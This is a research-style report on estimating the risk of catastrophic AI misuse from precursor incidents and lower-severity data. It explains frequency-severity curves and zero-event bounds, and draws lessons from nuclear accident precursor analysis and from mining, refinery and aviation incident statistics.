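# Estimating Catastrophic AI Risk from Precursor Incidents and Lower-Severity Misuse Data

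## Frequency-severity curves and the missing data at the severe end

Estimating catastrophic AI risk means assigning probabilities to events that nobody has yet observed, such as an attack in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. Less severe misuse leaves far more evidence. Criminals use AI to commit fraud and break into computer networks, companies ban users who ask for help with weapons, and police arrest plotters who consulted a chatbot. Nuclear regulators have long used minor reactor faults, which they call precursors, to estimate the chance of a serious accident. The same approach might work for AI misuse, but only if small events help predict large ones.

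*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes its definition of risk from safety engineering, where a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. A frequency-severity curve plots likelihood against consequence for a whole class of scenarios.

### Reading the curve

A frequency-severity curve shows an amount of harm on the horizontal axis and the number of events per year that cause at least that much harm on the vertical axis. When the harm is measured in deaths, engineers call the graph an F-N curve, for frequency and number. The table gives invented counts for an imaginary kind of attack over four years.

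| Deaths in the event | Events in four years | Events at least this severe | Events per year at least this severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 to 99 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 to 999 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0 | none observed |

The two right-hand columns are running totals, added upwards from the bottom row. Sixteen attacks killed 10 to 99 people and four killed more, so 20 attacks, or five a year, killed at least 10. The curve therefore passes through 5 at 10 deaths. Subtracting the next row's rate of one a year gives the rate for attacks that killed 10 to 99 people, which is four a year. The curve never rises from left to right, because every attack that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

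Counting events "at least this severe" suits the decisions people make with these curves, which usually concern a limit that harm should not pass. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to a figure for expected harm. If events arrive independently, a frequency of λ per year converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) that at least one occurs in a year, so a frequency of one per year means a 63% chance.

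The bottom row of the table, the tail, is empty, but it may matter more than the rest. In the invented data, attacks ten times as deadly are a fifth as common, so each tenfold step in severity contributes twice as many expected deaths as the one before. If the pattern continued, most of the expected deaths would come from attacks larger than any in the table. Real damage may follow a similar pattern. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats damage per cyberattack as probably fat-tailed, with rare catastrophes making up a substantial part of expected harm.

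### What a run of zero events rules out

The four-year record contains no catastrophes, so dividing the count by the number of years would put an implausible rate of zero in the bottom row. Even if catastrophes occurred once a decade on average, about two out of three four-year periods would pass without one.

A count of zero is better used to estimate how high the true rate could be before seeing no events would be surprising. If events are independent and occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Statisticians commonly treat a result as surprising when its chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per year.

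OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so T for widely available chatbots is about four years. The public record for those years appears to contain no AI-assisted biological or chemical attack with mass casualties. Peter Bergen's history of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, covers events up to September 2026 and reports only crude chemical and biological weapons that caused few deaths. It also describes a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, whose members used AI to plan attacks and design explosives but not for weapons of mass destruction. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats effective AI-enabled bioweapons as a future threat to prevent. The absence of reports does not prove that no such attack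 happened. But an attack on that scale would be hard to miss, so it is more likely that investigators failed to discover AI's role in an attack than that the attack itself went unreported.

Four years without such an attack give an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year. This bound is very weak because a rate of 0.75 corresponds to a 53% chance of an attack in any one year. The record therefore rules out little beyond the view that such an attack is more likely than not every year.

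The estimates under debate lie far below that. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He put the annual probability at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if future AI systems gave substantial help with both laboratory work and attack planning and nobody added safeguards. His 90% range for the AI case runs from 0.15% to 13%, and even 13% is well below the upper bound from four years without an attack. Four such years have a 96% probability if the annual risk is 1.0% and a 99.4% probability if it is 0.15%, so the record barely helps to distinguish between the two estimates. It would take 300 years without an attack to bring the upper bound down to 1.0% a year, and 2,000 to bring it down to 0.15%.

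A single catastrophe would also leave the rate uncertain. One event in four years is consistent with any rate between about 0.013 and 1.2 a year, if the analyst allows a 5% chance of error at each end. The top of that range is more than 90 times the bottom.

### Two ways to use smaller events

Tail extrapolation fits a distribution to observed harms and extends it past the largest one. In the invented table, the frequency falls to a fifth with each tenfold rise in deaths. Continuing that pattern gives 0.2 attacks a year with at least 1,000 deaths, or one every five years, and 0.04 a year with at least 10,000. At 0.2 a year, four years would bring 0.8 such attacks on average and none 45% of the time, so the empty row is consistent with the extrapolation but gives it little support. In practice, analysts fit a power law or an extreme value distribution instead of extending a table by hand,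 but their estimates beyond the largest observed harm still come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

Precursor analysis starts from an observed event that completed part of the sequence leading to a catastrophe. The analyst multiplies its frequency by the conditional probability of catastrophe, meaning the chance that the rest of the sequence would have followed:

frequency of catastrophe = frequency of precursor × probability of catastrophe given the precursor

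Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups a year seriously attempt to obtain a weapon. They must still get the materials, make a working weapon, and deliver it. If the chances of success at these steps are 10%, 20% and 5%, each given success at the one before, the conditional probability of catastrophe given an attempt is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001. Ten attempts a year then imply 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. Errors in the three estimates multiply, so if each chance is really twice as high, the catastrophe rate is eight times as high.

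Possible precursors for AI misuse exist. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked the use of its systems for research that could have supported biological weapons (ABC7 Chicago, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Other industries already record such events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) reviews incident regimes in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, all of which count near misses or precursory harms as incidents.

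Tail extrapolation and precursor analysis need different data. A foiled plot with no casualties adds nothing to a curve fitted to death tolls, yet it may be the most informative precursor of the year. A million-dollar fraud belongs in a fit of financial losses, but it is not a step towards a biological attack. Unlike tail extrapolation, precursor analysis also has to start with an account of how a catastrophe would come about.

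Collecting more precursors does not by itself lower the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes. Ricin, a poison that attackers can extract from castor beans, is an example. GNET (2026), the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, cites an assessment that counted more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, mainly because the perpetrators' preparations were crude and impure. Forty events in 48 years is a rate of 0.83 a year. The zero-event bound works for trials as well as for years, so no catastrophes in 40 attempts puts the conditional probability of catastrophe below about 3/40, or 7.5%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.0625 catastrophes a year. The 40 cancels out, so this is the same bound, 3 divided by 48 years, that an empty 48-year record would give without any precursor data.

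Precursor data improve on simple counting only when analysts have separate evidence about the steps remaining between a precursor and a catastrophe. That evidence might come from laboratory trials, expert judgement, or records of how far each attempt got. In the ricin cases, the useful fact is that the product was impure, because it identifies the barrier that held and lets an analyst ask whether AI would lower it.

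### What the methods assume

The estimates depend mostly on the five assumptions listed below. Tail extrapolation requires the first four. Precursor analysis does not require a common scale, and it requires a single process only in the sense that the observed attempts must resemble those that could end in catastrophe.

- One process produces both the small events and the large ones. Bergen's history gives reason for doubt. Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, killed five people with anthrax in 2001. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 with guns in 2016. A single curve through both cases would mix methods with very different limits on the harm they can do.
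- The analyst knows what share of events reaches the records, at each level of severity. Public incident databases give only a lower bound on total harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, found little systematic data on how common or how severe AI-enabled scams and similar crimes are, and they warn that a rise in recorded cyberattacks may reflect better detection. Uneven detection bends the curve. If small events go missing more often than large ones, frequency seems to fall too slowly with severity, and the extrapolated tail comes out too high.
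- All the harms fit on a common scale. Stolen money, disabled hospitals and deaths do not share a unit, and a refused request to a chatbot has no obvious place on any of these scales.
- The process does not change over the period, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity. The 3/T bound needs it too, since it gives a year of light chatbot use the same weight as a year in which, by Bengio and colleagues' figure, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes incidents per unit of use that appear to be falling while the largest possible losses appear to be rising. If so, the curve is dropping at one end and lifting at the other, and a fit to past small losses would miss the part that is getting worse.
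- The sequence leading to catastrophe is known. This one applies to precursor analysis alone. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many frontier AI risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so that analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities. A precursor estimate covers only the paths on the list, and the total will be too low by whatever the missing paths contribute.

Righetti's model partly avoids the shortage of precursors. It also multiplies a chain of factors, but it starts from the number of people with relevant training instead of from observed attempts. It therefore doesn't need data on detected plots, but it does require a guess about how many trained people would ever make an attempt.

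### Who would use the result

To decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, most AI developers now rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that developers use these thresholds in place of likelihood and severity, and that historical data on rare, severe risks are sparse or absent. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This test does not include how often the scenario would occur. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. An estimated frequency-severity curve would let a developer ask how much a safeguard lowers the frequency of the worst events,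 and whether that is worth the burden on legitimate users.

Regulators need to decide whether a risk is tolerable. In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues propose, developers model the risk and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A limit might, for example, be 0.01 events a year with at least 1,000 deaths. The rate extrapolated from the invented table, 0.2 a year, is 20 times that limit. A developer whose only evidence was four years without a catastrophe could only put an upper bound of 0.75 a year on the rate, which would not show whether it met the limit.

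Insurers need the curve to estimate the expected loss, which sets the premium, and the size of a very bad year, which sets how much capital they must hold. *Dark Speculation* proposes estimating both without data on past catastrophes, by having one group write detailed scenarios and underwriters separately assign probabilities and losses to each. The capital requirement is harder to estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that for the same expected loss, more variable losses require much more capital. If the tail is heavy enough, a single loss can exceed everything else on the insurer's books, and selling more policies then increases the possible catastrophic loss faster than it increases premium income.

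## How nuclear regulators turn minor events into accident probabilities

Precursor analysis comes from the nuclear industry. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an Accident Sequence Precursor Program. Its analysts calculate how likely each failure of a pump, valve or generator at an operating reactor was to lead to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and melts or breaks up.

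### Origin and data

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power, based its estimates on models of how accidents might unfold. In 1978 the Lewis committee, a review group, recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make more use of operating records and apply the same kind of analysis to precursors. The NRC set up its precursor program in response (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The case for the program grew stronger in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the core was severely damaged. Work on the first precursor study began that June.

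The program starts with licensee event reports, which US law requires nuclear plant operators to file for every failure or degradation of a safety function and every departure from the conditions of their licence. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at each plant and can impose severe penalties, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), contractors at Idaho National Laboratory now review 100 to 200 reports in full each year and discard about 85% at the first screening.

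### From an event to a probability

The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Every path through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged. The analyst finds the observed event on the tree, marks the systems that failed as failed, and gives the systems that worked their ordinary probability of failing. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in damage and adds the results to get the conditional core damage probability, which is the nuclear version of the conditional probability of catastrophe.

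Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency diesel generators, diesel A, fails to start. Diesel B starts, but it normally has a 2% chance of failing. If it had failed, a steam-driven pump with a 5% chance of failing could have cooled the core until the plant's batteries ran out. There is a 10% chance that outside power would not have returned by then. If the pump had failed too, operators would have needed power back within half an hour, and there is a 50% chance they would have missed that deadline.

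| Diesel B | Steam-driven pump | Power returns in time | Core | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | not needed | safe | 0.98 |
| fails | works | yes | safe | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.0171 |
| fails | works | no | damaged | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0019 |
| fails | fails | yes | safe | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| fails | fails | no | damaged | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |

The two damage paths add up to 0.0024, or about one in 400. Analysts usually then replace a failure that occurred with the chance that operators could not have fixed it in time, as *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains. If technicians had an even chance of starting diesel A by hand, the result would fall to 0.0012.

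The ordinary failure probabilities also come from operating records. In the first study, analysts rated each failure 0.1, 0.5 or 1 according to how hard it would have been to repair in time. They added up the ratings for each safety function and divided the total by an estimate of how often plants had needed it (NRC, *RPA Meeting Minutes*, 1983).

Many precursors involve no disturbance. Suppose a test finds that diesel A has been broken for a month. If outside power fails 0.03 times a year, the chance of a power loss in that month was 0.0025. A power loss would have had a 0.0024 probability of causing core damage with diesel A broken, compared with 0.000048 with both diesels available. The fault therefore raised the probability of core damage by 0.0025 × (0.0024 − 0.000048), or about six in a million.

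According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event is a precursor if the core damage probability assigned to it is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. The threshold can be higher for disturbances, which excludes routine shutdowns. The hypothetical power loss would be a significant precursor, and the month with a broken diesel would be an ordinary one. A similar power loss occurred in February 1996, when a storm cut Catawba 2 in South Carolina off from the grid and a faulty breaker kept one of its generators from supplying power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage for that event at 0.002.

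### The first estimate

The first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* by Minarick and Kukielka (1982), covered 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 event reports, examined 529 in detail, and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. They used the conditional probabilities to estimate that core damage occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Risk assessments based on models averaged about 0.3 per thousand.

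Most of the estimate came from three events: the Three Mile Island accident, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. The Browns Ferry fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. At Rancho Seco, false readings led operators to believe that the steam generators held enough water, and the generators boiled dry.

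In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983), who directed the NRC's research office, compared the study's figures with an industry review's. The last column uses the study's 432 reactor-years to convert its figures to rates, and the bottom row shows what remains of the upper estimate of 4.5.

| Event | Conditional probability, first study | Conditional probability, industry review | Contribution per thousand reactor-years, first study |
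|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| Browns Ferry 1 | 0.39 | 0.0036 | 0.9 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | | | 0.7 |

The three events make up 84% of the upper estimate. A single accident accounts for half of the estimate, so much of the uncertainty in calculating a rate from one event carries over to the result. One accident in 432 reactor-years is consistent with rates from about 0.1 to 11 per thousand reactor-years (a 90% confidence interval).

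### Objections and replies

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviewed the study for the industry and concluded in 1982 that its estimate was 30 times too high. INPO's reviewers argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have cooled the core, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that operators would have improvised. They also gave credit for safety improvements made after Three Mile Island.

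Minogue replied that the study estimated risk in 1969 to 1979, not later risk, so later improvements were irrelevant. INPO's factor of 30 apparently came from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the remaining probabilities. When the NRC compared the estimates on the same basis, they differed by a factor of about four to seven. INPO had also extended the observation period to some 1,500 reactor-years worldwide without searching the added years for precursors. This increased the denominator of the rate without changing the numerator, which is why Three Mile Island counts as only 0.27 in the table.

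INPO's criticism of the individual probabilities was better supported. Two groups of specialists had produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than 100 for the fire at Browns Ferry and almost 700 for the event at Rancho Seco. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety thought large differences would probably remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees, because the estimates depended so heavily on judgement. Mistakes about a plant's design could have as large an effect. The owner of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin complained that the study was wrong about the reactor's cooling systems, and the correction cut one event's probability from 0.018 to 0.00012. The NRC's list of significant precursors still gives 0.02 for what appears to be the same event.

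After the reviews, the study's team lowered its estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per thousand. The NRC did not adopt the estimate as an official position. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the agency's licensing boards that the figure was a contractor's assessment of past risk, and that modifications the NRC had already required should remove about 85% of that risk.

Minogue thought the program was most reliable at identifying the most dangerous events and least reliable at estimating the frequency of core damage. His reason applies to any precursor analysis. Analysts observe the start of an accident sequence directly, but they rely more on extrapolation with each later step. Even the failure probability of auxiliary feedwater, an important backup cooling system, was based on only eight events.

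### Why the sum of conditional probabilities runs high

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the reasoning behind such estimates. The expected number of accidents is a sum over all conditions that could lead to one, with each condition's chance of arising multiplied by its conditional core damage probability. Analysts cannot observe those chances directly, so they add up the conditional probabilities of the conditions that did arise:

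expected accidents ≈ sum of conditional core damage probabilities over observed precursors

Dividing the sum of these probabilities by reactor-years gives an accident frequency. The usual rules can overestimate it because they count a backup that failed as a certain failure, but still assign a backup that worked its normal probability of failing. Suppose that plants with a single backup system lose outside power 1,000 times, that the backup fails 1% of the time, and that its failure always damages the core. The expected number of accidents is ten. The 990 power losses in which the backup worked each receive a probability of 0.01, which adds up to 9.9, and the ten accidents each receive 1. The total is 19.9, nearly twice the correct number. If each plant has two backups, with the second called on only when the first fails, the same rules give about three times the correct number.

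Three Mile Island is an example of this problem. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve might have closed, so the same circumstances would not always damage the core, and giving the accident a probability of 1 overcounts it. The consistent approach is to decide in advance which part of a sequence counts as the precursor and use ordinary probabilities for the rest, even when the accident happened. In the invented example, each of the 1,000 power losses would then receive a probability of 0.01, for the correct total of ten. The NRC's reactor regulation office proposed a similar division in 1982. Minogue noted that the method is unbiased only if analysts make the division beforehand.

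The sum can also count the same accident sequence twice. If power is lost but the backup works, the event adds the probability that the backup would have failed. Finding a broken backup adds the probability of losing power. Each type of event gives its own estimate of the same accident rate, so adding the two estimates doubles the result. Minogue therefore held that a frequency calculation should include only events in which a disturbance, such as a power loss, occurred.

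The first study reported that it might have overcounted by up to a factor of three. The reactor regulation office thought the factor could be considerably higher. The advisory committee found no clearly right method.

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the sum with three of them on events from 1990 to 1993. This comparison shows how much the estimators disagree, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true frequency. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used a simulation to test which of several estimators were most suitable in practice. In a simulation, researchers set the true frequency, so they can measure each estimator's error.

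An unbiased estimator can still be of little use. Counting only actual accidents is unbiased, but with 100 power losses instead of 1,000, the estimate would be zero 37% of the time. Assigning each power loss an accident probability of 0.01 gives one expected accident every time, which is correct if the 0.01 is correct.

### Failures with a common cause

Estimates can also be too low, because one fault may disable several systems. The invented tree used the ordinary 2% chance of failure for diesel B even though diesel A had just failed. If contaminated fuel stopped diesel A, diesel B's chance of failing might be 20%, which would raise the conditional core damage probability from 0.0024 to 0.024. Such a fault occurred at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, when resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps.

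*An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) observes that a safety system's chance of failing is generally different in an accident than in normal operation. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that calculated core damage frequencies are too optimistic because they cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the disturbances they guard against.

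Precursor analysis is less prone than a pure model to the error of treating linked failures as independent. When two systems fail together, the analyst enters both as failed and has to assume independence only for the remaining steps. Minogue believed that much of the gap between precursor and model estimates came from linked failures and subtle interactions that the models of the time could not represent. If so, part of the gap arose because the model estimates were too low, not because the precursor estimate was too high.

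### Comparison with later experience

In the more than 40 years since Three Mile Island, the United States has operated roughly 100 commercial reactors, for a total of at least 4,000 reactor-years, without another core damage accident. A rate of 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years would have produced between 7 and 18. Even at the lower rate, the chance of seeing none is about 0.1%, so the rate estimated for the 1970s cannot have continued. Either reactors became safer or the estimate was too high from the start, and the accident-free record is consistent with both.

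The program's later results point to a large improvement. Sattison reports that the second study, covering 1980 and 1981, estimated 0.16 accidents per thousand reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 4,000 reactor-years would be 0.64, with a 53% chance of none. Wheatley and colleagues find that the US rate fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to new equipment and lessons from the accident. The NRC lists 16 significant precursors from 1980 onwards, only four of which occurred after 1986, the last in 2002.

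Part of the decline may come from changes in method. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the program's reports because the selection rules and models changed so often. The NRC acknowledges that its early screening probably missed precursors, and that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some it found. Small and large precursors can also move in opposite directions, so tracking only the smallest can make reactors seem to be getting more dangerous. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reported that between 1993 and 2002, precursors with probabilities from one to ten in a million became more common, while those from ten to 100 in a million became rarer.

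Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents worldwide in 15,000 reactor-years, or 0.33 per thousand. Guidelines for older plants set a limit of 0.1 per thousand, which corresponds to at most 1.5 expected accidents over the same number of reactor-years. But three of the five accidents happened at Fukushima after one tsunami. If those three count as one event, the total falls to three, and a true rate of 0.1 per thousand would produce three or more accidents about 19% of the time.

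### Conditions the method relied on

The same arithmetic could be applied to AI misuse, but nuclear analysts had the advantage of working with known designs. American plants use two basic types of reactor, and analysts could consult a safety report on each plant to see which systems could stop a fault from leading to core damage. Even so, Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

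Analysts also had a nearly complete set of reports. Inspectors on site could notice a failure that an operator left out, so a fall in reports was unlikely to mean that operators had stopped reporting. The denominator, operating time, was reliable because it was easy to count, and reactor-years at different plants were similar enough for an industry average to have some meaning.

Finally, the failures were accidental, so their timing and location did not depend on anyone looking for weaknesses. A saboteur could wait until a pump's backup was out for maintenance, or might try another route after one weakness was repaired. The NRC's program does not try to model such behaviour, and it excludes security-related event reports.

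## Whether minor events predict major accidents: aviation, workplaces and chemical plants

Nuclear analysts count only the faults that bring a reactor closer to core damage. Safety managers in other industries have often counted minor accidents of every kind, believing that a site with fewer of them will also have fewer deaths. Inferring catastrophic AI risk from the total amount of AI-assisted crime would rely on a similar belief.

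### Heinrich's ratio

The belief that minor events predict major accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle. Rebbitt (2014) writes in *Pyramid Power* that the triangle has reached "cult-like status" in the profession. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio against them.

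The theory claims that the ratio of small to large accidents is stable, so a count of small accidents gives an expected number of large ones. It also claims that small and large accidents share causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones.

A stable ratio of minor to major accidents is of little use unless the two share causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine has 300 harmless accidents, 29 minor injuries and one death in a year. Handling tools and materials causes 280 of the harmless accidents and 28 of the minor injuries. Falling rock causes the other 20 harmless accidents, one minor injury and the death. Better gloves and lifting equipment could eliminate 94% of the small accidents without preventing the death, while better roof supports would prevent the death but only 6% of the small accidents.

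### Tests in mines and on building sites

The largest test of the theory comes from American mines, which must report accidents to a federal regulator. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012. For each death, the mines reported about two permanently disabling injuries, 129 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days, 62 lesser injuries and 29 near misses. Near misses should be the most common category, but mines must report only certain kinds, such as roof falls and fires, so the ratio depends partly on the reporting rules.

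Yorio and Moore then tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each near miss by 1.08. But large mines have more accidents of every kind. When the analysis controlled for hours worked and for the other types of accident, the multipliers fell to 1.37 and 1.02, though both were still statistically significant. The remaining injuries, 86% of the non-fatal records, no longer predicted deaths.

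A different measure of severity gave the theory more support. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none, after controlling for hours worked. But Yorio and Moore chose the boundaries between groups after trying several, which tends to exaggerate differences. Their models also did not control for the type of mine, although the sample ranged from coal mines to sand and gravel pits. Part of the association may exist because some types of mining are more dangerous than others.

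The results also do not give a fixed ratio between small and large accidents. About 25 near misses raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury does in the simple models, and about 16 do in the models with controls. (Yorio and Moore give 83, apparently because they divided the percentage increases instead of compounding them.) Yorio and Moore conclude that fewer small accidents should mean fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion.

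The claim about shared causes has less support. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten leading causes for each level of severity in the same mines. The table shows five of them.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Lesser injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | 15% | under 0.3% |
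| Roof falls | 9% | 3% | 4% | 73% |
| Handling materials | under 1.4% | 34% | 35% | under 0.3% |
| Hand tools | under 1.4% | 9% | 21% | under 0.3% |

Handling materials and using hand tools caused more than half of the lesser injuries but less than 3% of the deaths. Haulage killed the most miners but hardly appears among the reported near misses, because the regulator does not require mines to report a truck narrowly missing someone. Handling materials also caused 46% of the permanently disabling injuries, the category that best predicted deaths. The link between those injuries and deaths may therefore come partly from other differences between mines, such as management quality or the type of work.

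Safety managers have noticed the same mismatch. Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to sprains and strains. Senior managers resisted this because they believed in Heinrich's triangle.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible association between injuries and deaths at ten construction companies. It measured injuries by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. The paper infers that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, but it also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, which weakens that inference. If only 4% of the variation reflects real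 differences in safety, the injury rate's correlation with deaths can be at most about 0.2 (the square root of 0.04), even if injuries and deaths have identical causes. The study is better evidence that injury rates are too noisy to reveal a company's risk of deaths than that injuries and deaths are unrelated.

### The Texas City explosion

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. In 2007, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its US refineries for a sign of acceptable process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions).

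Injury rates mostly reflect events such as falls, cuts and strains. Handrails and protective clothing prevent many of these, but keeping a tower from overflowing requires level gauges, alarms, operating procedures and a safe place for excess liquid to go. Records of earlier releases of flammable material gave a better warning. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight serious ones from the same stack. In those cases the vapour had already escaped, and a disaster required only a large enough cloud, a source of ignition and people nearby.

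One refinery explosion shows that injury rates can improve while the risk of a disaster remains high. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, especially since nobody appoints a panel to study refineries that have low injury rates and no explosions.

### Incident rates and deaths in aviation

Airlines collect several kinds of data on minor events. According to *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, the traditional source is a written report, usually by a pilot, and NASA introduced a reporting system in the mid-1970s. Airlines also analyse flight-recorder data, which can reveal hard landings or badly flown approaches, and send observers to watch crews at work. Unlike written reports, flight-recorder data does not depend on anyone's willingness to report a mistake.

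In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether incident rates track the risk to passengers. They measured risk as the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, so a crash that killed a fifth of the passengers counted one-fifth as much as a crash that killed all of them. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US domestic airlines doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

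Barnett and Wang also compared major US airlines with each other, using data from January 1990 to March 1996. Airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Careful airlines may report more incidents, which might explain the first correlation, but serious accidents are hard to hide, and their correlation is the most negative.

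Chance is a more likely explanation. The comparison covered only airlines with annual revenue above $1 billion. If there were ten, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. Differences in death risk were also uncertain, because seven large airlines and their predecessors had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir accounted for more than half of the losses, but even if all the airlines were equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one would do at least that badly. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that incident-prone airlines are safer, but they don't support using raw incident rates as a substitute for death rates.

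In aviation, as in mining, the most common harmful events differ from the deadliest. Turbulence caused more injury accidents than anything else in 2021, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but all four fatal accidents that year involved loss of control or flight into terrain.

### Weighting incidents by their danger

Barnett later dealt with this problem in *Airlines as Baseball Players* by weighting each incident by the average share of passengers killed in similar past events. If a type of runway incident kills everyone on board in one case out of 100 and no one in the other 99, each such incident counts as 0.01 of a full loss, whatever its actual outcome. This weight is the aviation counterpart of a conditional core damage probability. Barnett and three students applied the method to about 5,000 US incidents and accidents from 1994 to 2008, with the following results for scheduled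 flights.

| Year | Actual risk of death per flight | Risk after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
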